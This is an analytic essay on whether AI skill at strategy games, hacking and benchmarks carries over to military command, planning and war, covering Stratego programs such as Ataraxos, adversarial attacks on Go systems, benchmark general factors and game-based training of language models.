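# Whether AI capabilities generalise across strategic and military domains

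## What would it mean for AI skill at games or hacking to carry over to war?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system generalises when it performs well on tasks or in conditions that differ from those in its training. This matters to armed forces because AI's best-known victories over people have come outside war. AI systems have beaten leading human players at chess, Go, poker, Stratego and the video game StarCraft II, and some can break into computer networks with little human help. Predictions about AI in war often start from these results because nobody can stage a fair match between human and machine commanders in a real war.

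The usual inference is that AI will beat people at war because it already beats them at strategy games and some hacking tasks. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, made a careful version of this argument based on games. He pointed out that AI players in computer strategy games have the same information, resources and units as their human opponents, so any advantage must come from how they process information, decide and act. He concluded that machines can greatly outperform people at command and control, the military term for directing forces. He accepted that the algorithms behind the game victories would not work in real combat, but he expected advantages such as speed, precision, coordination and calculated risk-taking to carry over.

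An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, draws the comparison more loosely. It predicts that generative AI will challenge commanders' handling of battlefield tactics, as with chess, Risk and Go. But the programs that mastered chess and Go were specialised game players, not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, so the records of the two kinds of system need separate study.

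### Three kinds of transfer

Skill transfers when it carries over from one task to another. Someone who expects AI skill to transfer to war may be thinking of a single trained system, a training method, or a general-purpose model.

Transfer by the same trained system would mean, for example, that a program trained to play StarCraft II could direct real troops. Hardly anyone argues that it could. David Silver, a researcher on AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system built by the AI company DeepMind, told Fortune (2019) that it had no immediate, direct military application. Even small changes within one game can stop a trained system from working. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games. But Scharre reports that whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery"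 on the model before it could work with the changes.

Transfer by the same training method is a more serious possibility. Many game-winning systems were trained by self-play, in which a system improves by playing very many games against copies of itself. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an AI trained this way to play Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces from the other. One neural network proposes moves and predicts who will win. As it plays against itself, training shifts probability towards the decisions that led to wins, in large steps at first and smaller ones later. A separate network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where their true identities are on record. During a match, Ataraxos generates likely arrangements of the hidden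 pieces, plays out candidate moves under each one, and uses the results to adjust its choice.

The researchers then applied the same techniques to a faster variant of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. They matched or beat the best existing results in all of them. The techniques carried over, but the trained Stratego player did not, so each game needed its own training. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A writer on The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, had earlier set a similar condition, suggesting that the general architecture of OpenAI's Dota system could extend to planning military operations if it had "an appropriate learning space". Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty in applying these methods to war.

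When one general-purpose model transfers skills between tasks, it needs no new training for each one. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose AI models trained mainly on text. An agent is a language model that developers have connected to software tools and allowed to take a series of actions towards a goal. The same model might search a server for security flaws and then draft a supply plan. The US military is already spreading such models through its offices. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its GenAI.mil platform in August 2026 for work including document-heavy planning and logistics.

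The broadest AI forecasts are of this general-purpose kind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as expecting AI "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its present rate, which he called uncertain. That implicitly includes war, but the forecast is based on a general trend in AI, not on military tests.

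Games and hacking therefore supply evidence for different claims. Ataraxos shows that a training method can succeed in several settings, but it is almost no evidence of whether a language model can plan a military campaign. Hacking agents mostly run on language models, so their successes are more direct evidence of what a general-purpose model might do in a headquarters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that an objection to one type of military AI will not always apply to another, because the label covers so many types of system. For the same reason, an achievement by one type of system may not show what another can do.

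### Levels of war, courses of action and wargames

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the conduct of single engagements, as when a fighter pilot decides whether to fire at an aircraft approaching head-on. The operational level is the conduct of campaigns, where a staff might decide which targets to attack over the next three days and with which aircraft. The strategic level is the use of war for political ends, and a typical decision is whether to accept a ceasefire that leaves the enemy holding some territory.

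Strategy games mostly exercise skills that belong to the two lower levels of war. The rules fix the aim, so a player never has to decide what the war is for or when a partial success is good enough. AI players may be strongest at the lowest level. Scharre observed that in StarCraft II and Dota 2 they relied heavily on small-unit tactics, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning.

Much operational planning consists of preparing courses of action, the military term for proposed ways of carrying out a mission. A staff develops and compares several, and a commander chooses among them. Software has supported this work since the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe current systems that can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action.

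Military staffs can try out their plans in a wargame, an exercise or simulation of conflict in which players' decisions shape what happens. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) traces the practice from maps, counters and written rules to computer-assisted systems. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes the usual sequence at the US Naval War College: players write orders, adjudicators acting as subordinate commanders carry them out, experts determine the outcome of any combat, and the next turn begins. The players can also be AI systems. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a wargame in which AI players faced a border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations.

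### What makes a task easier for AI to master

Superhuman performance has come soonest on tasks with certain features:

- fixed rules
- a cheap and accurate simulator
- a fast and clear measure of success
- plentiful data
- stable conditions
- few consequences outside the task itself.

These features help because self-play and similar methods learn by trial and error. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a system to play an online strategy game, using a simulator that can run over 40 million frames a second on a single graphics chip. After seven days of training on four chips, the system could beat the two strongest human players. By contrast, Compton and colleagues report that one large naval wargame, Global 21, took over 700 people nine days of 20 hours each.

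A wargame with human players can normally be run only once or twice, but AI players make thousands of runs possible, according to Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner. Even with that speed, the games are a poor guide to war if the simulated enemy doesn't behave like a real one.

The fullest comparison of games with military work comes from RAND, a US research organisation that advises the Air Force. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) scored ten games and ten command processes on ten sources of difficulty, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). The typical game had 2.5 of these difficulties and the typical command process had nine. The gap is somewhat inflated, because the games included tic-tac-toe and Tetris, and because the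 team scored games from documents and experience but command processes from interviews with serving officers and other specialists. Still, even StarCraft II scored zero for poor data, changing conditions, unclear goals and outside risk.

The two groups had similar scores for complexity, meaning the number of possible situations and actions. Planners can ignore many low-level details. To plan a cruise missile's route, for instance, they only have to set waypoints. The size of a problem therefore explains little of the difference between Go and the work of a headquarters. Hidden information also explains less than it once did, now that Ataraxos has mastered a game with more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements of pieces.

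The table applies the six features to five tasks. Walsh and colleagues scored Go directly. They also scored air attack planning, which is one part of a campaign plan, and nuclear retargeting, which is much narrower than a nuclear crisis. They did not score network intrusions or air duels, so those ratings are inferences from how such contests work.

| Feature | Go | Network intrusion | Air duel | Campaign plan | Nuclear crisis |
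|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Partly: software follows rules, but defenders can change it | Partly: the physics is fixed, the enemy's tactics are not | No | No |
| Cheap, accurate simulator | Yes: the game itself | Mostly: a copy of the network | Partly: good for flight, weaker for sensors and opponents | Hardly | No |
| Fast, clear measure of success | Yes | Mostly: access gained or not | Yes | Partly: targets have priorities, but results come slowly | Hardly |
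| Plentiful data | Yes | Mostly | Partly: much from simulation, little from combat | Hardly | No |
| Stable conditions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hardly | No |
| Few outside consequences | Yes | Only on a test network | Only in a simulator | No | No |

The order of the columns depends a good deal on how well each activity can be simulated. Engineers can copy a computer network almost exactly because it consists of software. They can model the physical world of an air duel reasonably well. A campaign depends much more on what the enemy chooses to do, and Walsh and colleagues found that models of an adversary's behaviour are less mature than models of physics. They also noted that some command processes offer only dozens of past cases to learn from. Researchers can put language models into simulated nuclear crises, as *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) does, but they can't check the simulation against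 a real nuclear war between two nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

Campaign plans lack a clear measure of success for a similar reason. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning by language models, grades each plan on criteria that experts wrote and tied to US joint planning doctrine. A high score means that a plan meets professional standards, but graders cannot look up whether it would have defeated an enemy.

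A language model can attempt a task without a simulator, so these features are a weaker guide to general-purpose models than to self-play systems. They still affect how far anyone can train such a model on a task and how confidently anyone can judge its performance.

### What "outperform" can mean

A claim that AI outperforms people may mean that it is faster, that its work is better on average, or that it beats the best human expert. The claim may also compare AI with people who have tools of their own, or with an opponent who adapts. A system can pass some of these tests and fail others.

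In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described in War on the Rocks, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, while human planners took roughly 19 minutes. Assessors rated 97 per cent of the AI's solutions viable, against 48 per cent of the humans'. But the vendor had cleaned and organised the data before the system received the problem, and the AI's time doesn't include that work. "Viable" meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, so the ratings don't show that the plans would beat an enemy. Experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions that made some of the options unworkable.

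At the 2025 Stratego world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees who wanted to try it. Sokota and colleagues report that it also won 15 games, drew four and lost one in a separate match against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. No military planner has a comparable record, because officers do not play hundreds of ranked campaigns against one another. A finding that AI beats "human planners" therefore depends heavily on which planners took part.

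Comparing AI with unaided people may also be too easy a test, because modern staffs use software. RAND's *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (2020) recalls that Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, promoted human-machine teams by pointing to freestyle chess, in which people and computers play together. As Walsh and colleagues note, the strongest chess players are now purely computational, so a human partner no longer adds strength in chess. Evidence from Nellis suggests that people still improve the results in planning, at least for now, since the software's output needed expert correction.

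An adaptive opponent is the hardest test and the most relevant to war. Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to find a weakness in Ataraxos, knowing it would not adjust to him, and he still lost heavily. By contrast, human players found situations that the poker program Libratus handled badly, and its developers had to run more calculations overnight to fix these weaknesses, according to Scharre. These opponents all had to follow the rules of a game. An enemy in war could feed a planning system decoy formations and spoofed signals without touching its software, as War on the Rocks points out, and a trial with carefully prepared data cannot show how well the system would resist such deception.

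## How did AI come to beat the best players of strategy games, and how far does that skill transfer?

AI systems first overtook the best human players in games where both sides can see the whole board. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Wins at games with hidden information came later. Libratus beat four leading poker players in 2017, and Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer at Stratego in July 2025. *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes Stratego as one of humanity's last refuges.

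Chess and Go programs look ahead through possible moves, estimate who is winning in the positions they reach, and choose the move with the best prospects. Early programs made these estimates using rules written by people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely from games against itself, and Scharre reports that it could consider 60,000 positions a second.

### Why hidden information makes games harder

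Looking ahead is less useful when a player doesn't know the current position. The value of a move then depends partly on what the player would have done with different pieces. If only strong Stratego pieces advance, for example, the opponent learns to retreat from every advance. A player must sometimes advance weak pieces too, so that the opponent cannot tell which pieces are strong.

The coin game matching pennies shows the principle. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who favours heads will lose on average to anyone who notices, so the safest strategy is to choose a side at random, with equal odds. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy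 gives the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent.

Simple self-play can fail to find this balance. One copy of a program starts to favour heads, the other learns to exploit it, the first switches to tails, and the cycle repeats. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind tried to prevent this cycling in DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program. Training penalised DeepNash for departing from a reference strategy until its play settled. The settled strategy became the new reference, and the process began again. In simple games these steps provably lead to an equilibrium, but a neural network playing full Stratego can only approximate one.

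DeepNash did not look ahead during a game or calculate what the hidden pieces might be. Methods that had done this in poker required too much computation as hidden information grew. A Texas hold'em player can hold one of only 1,326 hands, far fewer than the possible arrangements of Stratego pieces.

### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

Stratego players arrange their pieces in secret on a ten-by-ten board and then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the higher rank usually wins. A player wins the game by capturing the enemy's flag. Ataraxos has a set-up network to arrange its pieces, a move network to play them and a belief network to predict what the enemy's hidden pieces are.

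The set-up network places the 40 pieces one at a time, row by row, and learns from the results of the games that follow. When Sokota and colleagues replaced it with random arrangements, the system improved less during training, partly because the move network learned false assumptions about where an opponent would put particular pieces.

The move network receives the current board and a record of how each piece has behaved, such as whether it has moved, threatened an enemy or retreated. After each batch of self-play, training makes moves more likely if they turned out better than the network had predicted. The researchers trained only on moves whose results differed greatly from the prediction, at most a quarter of the total, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster.

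Training also encourages the move network to vary its play, strongly at first and less as training goes on. When the researchers reduced this encouragement too quickly, the network improved rapidly early on but then lost much of its ability to learn, and its play often became easy to exploit.

A simplified version of the belief network's task uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Seven of a player's 40 pieces, the flag and six bombs, cannot move. An enemy piece chosen at random therefore has a 17.5 per cent chance of being immovable at the start. Suppose that a movable piece stays still through the opening half the time, while an immovable one always does. The probability that a piece which has not moved is immovable is then:

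0.175 / (0.175 + 0.825 × 0.5) ≈ 0.30

So the probability has risen from 17.5 to about 30 per cent. If only a fifth of the movable pieces remain even later in the game, it rises to 51 per cent.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption about how often movable pieces stay still, because that depends on the opponent. A player can leave a strong piece in place so that it looks like a bomb. Ataraxos doesn't use a fixed rate. Its belief network learned from self-play, so its estimates fit an opponent who plays as Ataraxos does. To help it cope with human opponents, the researchers randomly disabled parts of the network during training, a common way to stop a network from relying too much on details of its training data.

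Before each move, the program simulates 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long. If 25 moves are legal, it tests each one against about 40 possible arrangements of the enemy's pieces. The move network plays both sides and estimates the result at the end of each continuation. Small differences in the average results strongly affect which move the program chooses. With the settings used against Niemeijer, if two moves started out equally likely and one raised the expected score by one percentage point, that move would become about two and a half times as likely as the other. The whole process takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one high-end chip.

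The search works only if it stays close to what the move network has already learned. The researchers measured this with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent. The move network was rated 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. When they removed the term that kept the search close to the move network, the rating fell to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had begun to exploit quirks of its simulated opponent, which was the move network itself, that other opponents did not share. Military planning software could fail in the same way if it tested its plans only against a simulated enemy that behaved like itself.

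### The results and cost of Ataraxos and DeepNash

Ataraxos won 85 per cent of the available points in its match against Niemeijer. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, told the researchers that margins between top players are normally very small because everyone has to take risks.

Players who studied its games noticed that it put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do and moved in ways that made its pieces hard to identify. It used some bluffs that people consider far too risky. It was also unusually strong in long-term positional play and in games where it knew less than its opponent.

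These results show limited generalisation. Ataraxos never trained on human games, but it beat human players with styles unlike its own. It also trained under a rule that ended a game as a draw after 100 moves without a battle, then played Niemeijer with the limit set at 200 moves. But the pieces, the board and the aim stayed the same.

DeepNash had a much weaker record against top players. Perolat and colleagues report that it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon games website in April 2022 and took third place in the site's rankings. Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstated its strength. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to search for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games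 and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won, including Niemeijer.

The two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Ataraxos played 163 million games in training, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash. Training its networks would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate the equivalent cost for DeepNash at $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took. Even if that estimate is too high, a small university team can now afford work that recently required a large company. Armed forces could afford it too, but they would need a suitable problem and a good simulator for it.

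### What carried over to other games

The other three games that Sokota and colleagues tried differed in how much training and adjustment the Ataraxos design needed.

| Game | Type of contest | Training of the networks that choose moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Two opponents with 40 pieces each | 16 high-end chips for one week | Beat the most decorated human player |
| Barrage Stratego | Two opponents with eight pieces each | Four high-end chips for 12 days | Won all four 50-game series against three top players |
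| Hanabi | Two to five players on the same side | One smaller chip for two days | Best average scores so far, between 24.4 and 24.9 out of 25 |
| *Dou dizhu* | One player against a team of two | Four high-end chips for two days | Beat the best existing programs |

Barrage Stratego is the closest of these games to the original, but even there the researchers had to change several settings. They first tested the system without search, and it beat Niemeijer 26 games to 21, with three draws. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, with five draws, although he had by then learned something about its style.

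The other games needed larger changes. For Hanabi, the team took its network designs from earlier research on that game. *Dou dizhu* allows so many combinations of cards that the team had the system build each play in smaller steps.

The Hanabi and *dou dizhu* results are not evidence that Ataraxos can work with people, because the team in both tests consisted of copies of the same system. Copies play the same way and can learn to interpret one another's signals, but human partners have their own habits.

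Similar methods also work in Generals.io, a game played in real time. Two players move armies around a grid, capture territory and try to take the enemy's base. Each player can see only the squares next to their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained a system to play the game, rewarding it only for the final result. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public website.

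The system learned to keep track of hidden information. Straka and colleagues found that, in one part of the network, attention tended to settle near the hidden enemy general. After the two sides had met but before the general came into view, attention peaked in or next to the correct area on 79 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for a random guess. The researchers caution that this pattern doesn't prove that the network used the information to choose its moves.

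Self-play still needed some help, because an untrained program making random moves on a full-sized map almost never captures the enemy general and so wins too rarely to learn. The researchers started training with the two generals only two to six squares apart and widened the gap in stages. They also checked their simulator against 10,000 games from the real website, and it matched every square on every turn. Simulations of war can't be checked this way because no comparable record of real wars exists.

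Obscuro, a system for Fog of War chess, reuses part of an existing program. In this version of chess, players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes how Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually no more than a million. It samples a few hundred of them and builds a tree of possible continuations. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium, extends the tree where further analysis looks most useful, and repeats this until its time runs out.

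Obscuro judges positions with the neural network from Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, so a trained component did carry over from one game to another. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced the network with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the original version won 81.9 per cent of the points against the altered one. But the altered version still narrowly beat the previous best program for Obscuro's game, so the search method was valuable even without the network.

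Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. It won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player. Zhang and Sandholm, who built it, acknowledge that they could borrow from Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, because the two games are so similar, and that some larger games have too many possible positions to list. Skill transferred most easily where most of the rules stayed the same, and nothing comparable to Stockfish exists for judging who is winning a military campaign.

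A report in Ars Technica suggested that Ataraxos could one day help decision makers with real problems involving hidden information, according to MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*. The US Office of Naval Research helped to fund both Ataraxos and Obscuro. But each system starts with a complete set of rules, and its designers know exactly which facts the opponent might be hiding. In war, a commander may face a weapon, a tactic or even an enemy that nobody anticipated.

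### Did the systems win by strategy or by speed?

Earlier successes in video games raised the question of what kind of skill AI had acquired. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, and OpenAI Five beat leading Dota 2 players the same year. Both games require players to control units continuously, so a program can win by planning better or by giving faster and more precise orders.

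Some of the AI systems' advantage clearly came from how quickly and precisely they controlled their units. Scharre describes AI systems without speed limits as practically invincible in small-unit fights, because they can dodge enemy fire. OpenAI gave its system a delay of 200 milliseconds to match human reaction times, but the system still countered attacks faster than people could. It also timed joint attacks precisely and used just enough force to destroy a target. After facing AlphaStar, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he had realised "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes". That approach works less well against a system that makes few careless errors.

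The systems also showed signs of strategic skill. OpenAI Five moved its characters between areas of the map more often than human teams did, and a professional who played AlphaStar said it used strategies he had not considered. But OpenAI Five adapted badly when its plan no longer suited the situation. When an audience gave it a weak set of characters, it kept using its familiar tactics and played poorly.

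The newer systems give better evidence of strategic skill. Fast reactions help little in Stratego, where players take turns and have time to think. In Generals.io, each player can give only one order every half-second, so a program cannot win by issuing hundreds of orders at once. Speed may still have helped the program, since people find it hard to make a considered decision twice a second. Obscuro's match also used a fast format, in which each player started with three minutes, although people normally play Fog of War chess at that pace.

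Training methods have also become simpler. According to Straka and colleagues, DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II in a league that included agents dedicated to exploiting the weaknesses of others. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 system partly against older versions of itself and designed extra rewards to guide its learning. The Generals.io system used neither technique, although its game is much simpler.

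For armed forces, a victory won through speed would count as much as any other, since, as Scharre points out, war has no rule requiring a fair contest. But the source of the advantage affects where it might carry over. Fast, precise control is most useful when software directs weapons or vehicles itself, and it would help much less with a decision that a government takes over several days.

### Opponents who search for weaknesses

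A program can beat every leading human player and still lose badly to an unusual opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. These programs lured KataGo into serious blunders and won more than 97 per cent of games, even at settings where KataGo plays better than any person.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs could easily beat these attacking programs. Yet the programs could beat KataGo, which could beat any amateur who played normally. A rating based on ordinary games cannot reveal this kind of weakness. Self-play may miss it too, because two copies of a strong program are unlikely to reach the strange positions that cause the mistakes.

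The same attack worked against other leading Go systems without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack and found that the basic weakness remained. Training against known attacks can make a system safer, but it doesn't ensure that the system has learned to resist similar ones.

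Developers can now also look for such weaknesses without first training a new opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a system performs badly. Tests that search for weaknesses are much harder to pass than a match against a champion. Niemeijer had 20 games to probe Ataraxos, but a program trained to attack it could play far more.

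A wartime enemy would usually have fewer chances to practise than the attackers in Go, who could play against KataGo as often as they liked, because an army would try to keep its planning software secret. Secrecy may not be enough, though, because the attack on KataGo also worked on programs that the attackers had not trained against. An enemy might practise on a similar system, or learn from how the real one behaved during a long war. Every copy of a program has the same blind spots, so one successful trick could work wherever an army used it. Human commanders also have blind spots, but two commanders seldom have exactly the same ones.

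### Alliances and negotiation

AI has a weaker record in games where players have to win other people's cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and form alliances, but nothing forces them to keep their promises when they all reveal their moves at the same time.

Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, combined a language model for negotiation with a separate method for planning moves. It ranked among the top 10 per cent of players in an online league, but Clubic reports that its creator described it as human-level and did not claim that it had clearly surpassed the best players. In bridge, an AI system beat world champions in 2022, but in a simplified version without the bidding, during which partners tell each other about their hidden cards.

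Self-play is less reliable in games like Diplomacy, which has seven players, because an equilibrium strategy is mathematically guaranteed to protect a player only in a two-sided contest with a single winner. With seven players, even an excellent strategy can fail if the others join forces against it. The right move also depends on whom the other players trust and which promises they expect people to keep, and a program that trains against copies of itself may settle on customs that no human shares. Scharre notes that developers of Diplomacy systems therefore have to train them on human data.

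Cicero's results are several years old, so they don't show the limit of what current systems could do. Language models may be better suited to this kind of game because they have learned from so much human writing. But the most decisive AI victories still come from contests between two sides with opposite aims. The Generals.io team tested its system only in one-on-one games and left the team and free-for-all versions for later work. Wars often involve allies who want different things and neutral states that could join either side, so strength in two-player games is poor evidence that a system could hold a coalition together or negotiate an end to the fighting.

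## Do general-purpose AI models improve in all fields together?

General-purpose AI models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's description of its method swaps these last two figures, but the gap is small either way.

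If this pattern held for every kind of work, a model's scores in mathematics and coding would be a fair guide to its skill at military tasks it hadn't been tested on. Whether the pattern holds that widely depends on why the scores move together.

### A general factor in test scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying ability, general intelligence, explained the pattern. Researchers look for such abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that tries to explain many correlations with a few underlying quantities, called factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

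Most studies of language models find a stronger general factor than that. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, covered 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models and five benchmarks.

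The answer depends heavily on which models and tests a study uses. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method of evaluating AI, argues that such studies conflict because they don't meet the conditions for factor analysis, one of which is a set of tests broad enough to cover most aspects of intelligence.

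Epoch AI uses the common pattern to build a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks in one version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. A statistical model assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, using the values that best fit the known scores. A system's expected score on a benchmark is low if its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, rises as capability increases, and levels off near the maximum. The shared scale lets Epoch AI compare old and new systems even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

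The index can show that one model is generally stronger than another, but a ten-point rise does not correspond to any fixed gain in practical skill. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 is not really the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130.

Part of the general factor also comes from comparing models of very different ages. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's analysis covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so the newer one wins nearly everywhere, which raises the correlations. Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by grouping models by release period. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among four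 models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend, but the drop is what one would expect if laboratories had begun to specialise.

### Why a general factor may not predict a new task

The simplest version of the theory is the one-factor model:

score = loading × general ability + a part specific to the task

The scores and general ability are standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. A task's loading measures how strongly its score depends on general ability. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tasks' scores is the product of their loadings.

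Suppose coding has a loading of 0.9 and an untested military task has a loading of 0.3. The correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so a model two standard deviations above average at coding would be expected to score only 0.54 standard deviations above average on the military task. Differences in coding skill would account for about 7 per cent of the differences in military skill, because 0.27 squared is about 0.07.

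A strong general factor among existing benchmarks doesn't rule out a weak link between general ability and performance on a military task. If ten benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, it explains 81 per cent of the variation in their scores. Adding a military task with a loading of 0.3 lowers the average only to about 74 per cent, even though the factor explains just 9 per cent of the variation in scores on that task. The loading of 0.3 is made up for this example. The real one could be much higher, but measuring it requires testing several models on the task.

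Even a high loading would not show how well models perform relative to people, because standardised scores only compare models with each other. The models could rank in the same order at coding and at campaign planning even if the best one codes better than most programmers but plans worse than a junior officer.

### Transferable skill or broad training?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

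In the deep world, models would get better at military tasks as a by-product of commercial progress, whereas in the contingent world they would improve only if someone trained them for those tasks.

Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern in the variation that its general factor did not explain. This pattern separated models that were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding by AI agents. That focus had not made them equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent view, and the pattern was only borderline significant. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, although such training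 might itself produce skills that transfer.

### Training language models on games

Researchers can separate the two causes by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. Several teams have done this with games, which is directly relevant to whether strategic skill carries over to other tasks.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models by having them play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, with a reward only for winning. This training raised one model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from an average of 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average to only 39.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues found habits from the games in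 the models' written reasoning that also help in mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

The gains varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2.0 points. The games may mainly have helped less fully trained models use abilities they already had. But Liu and colleagues found that a model with earlier training in reasoning also benefited.

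*Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model that handles both images and text. After training on the video game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects, it scored 0.5 per cent higher in mathematics and 28.7 per cent higher in geometry than a comparable model trained on mathematical and geometric problems.

A follow-up study gives reason for caution about individual scores. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the SPIRAL training with its official code and the same four-billion-parameter model. On a set of questions from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the model's score fell from 50 to 45 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent on the same test. The model still gained about 18 points on another mathematics test, so the transfer had not disappeared, but its size depends on details of training and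 measurement.

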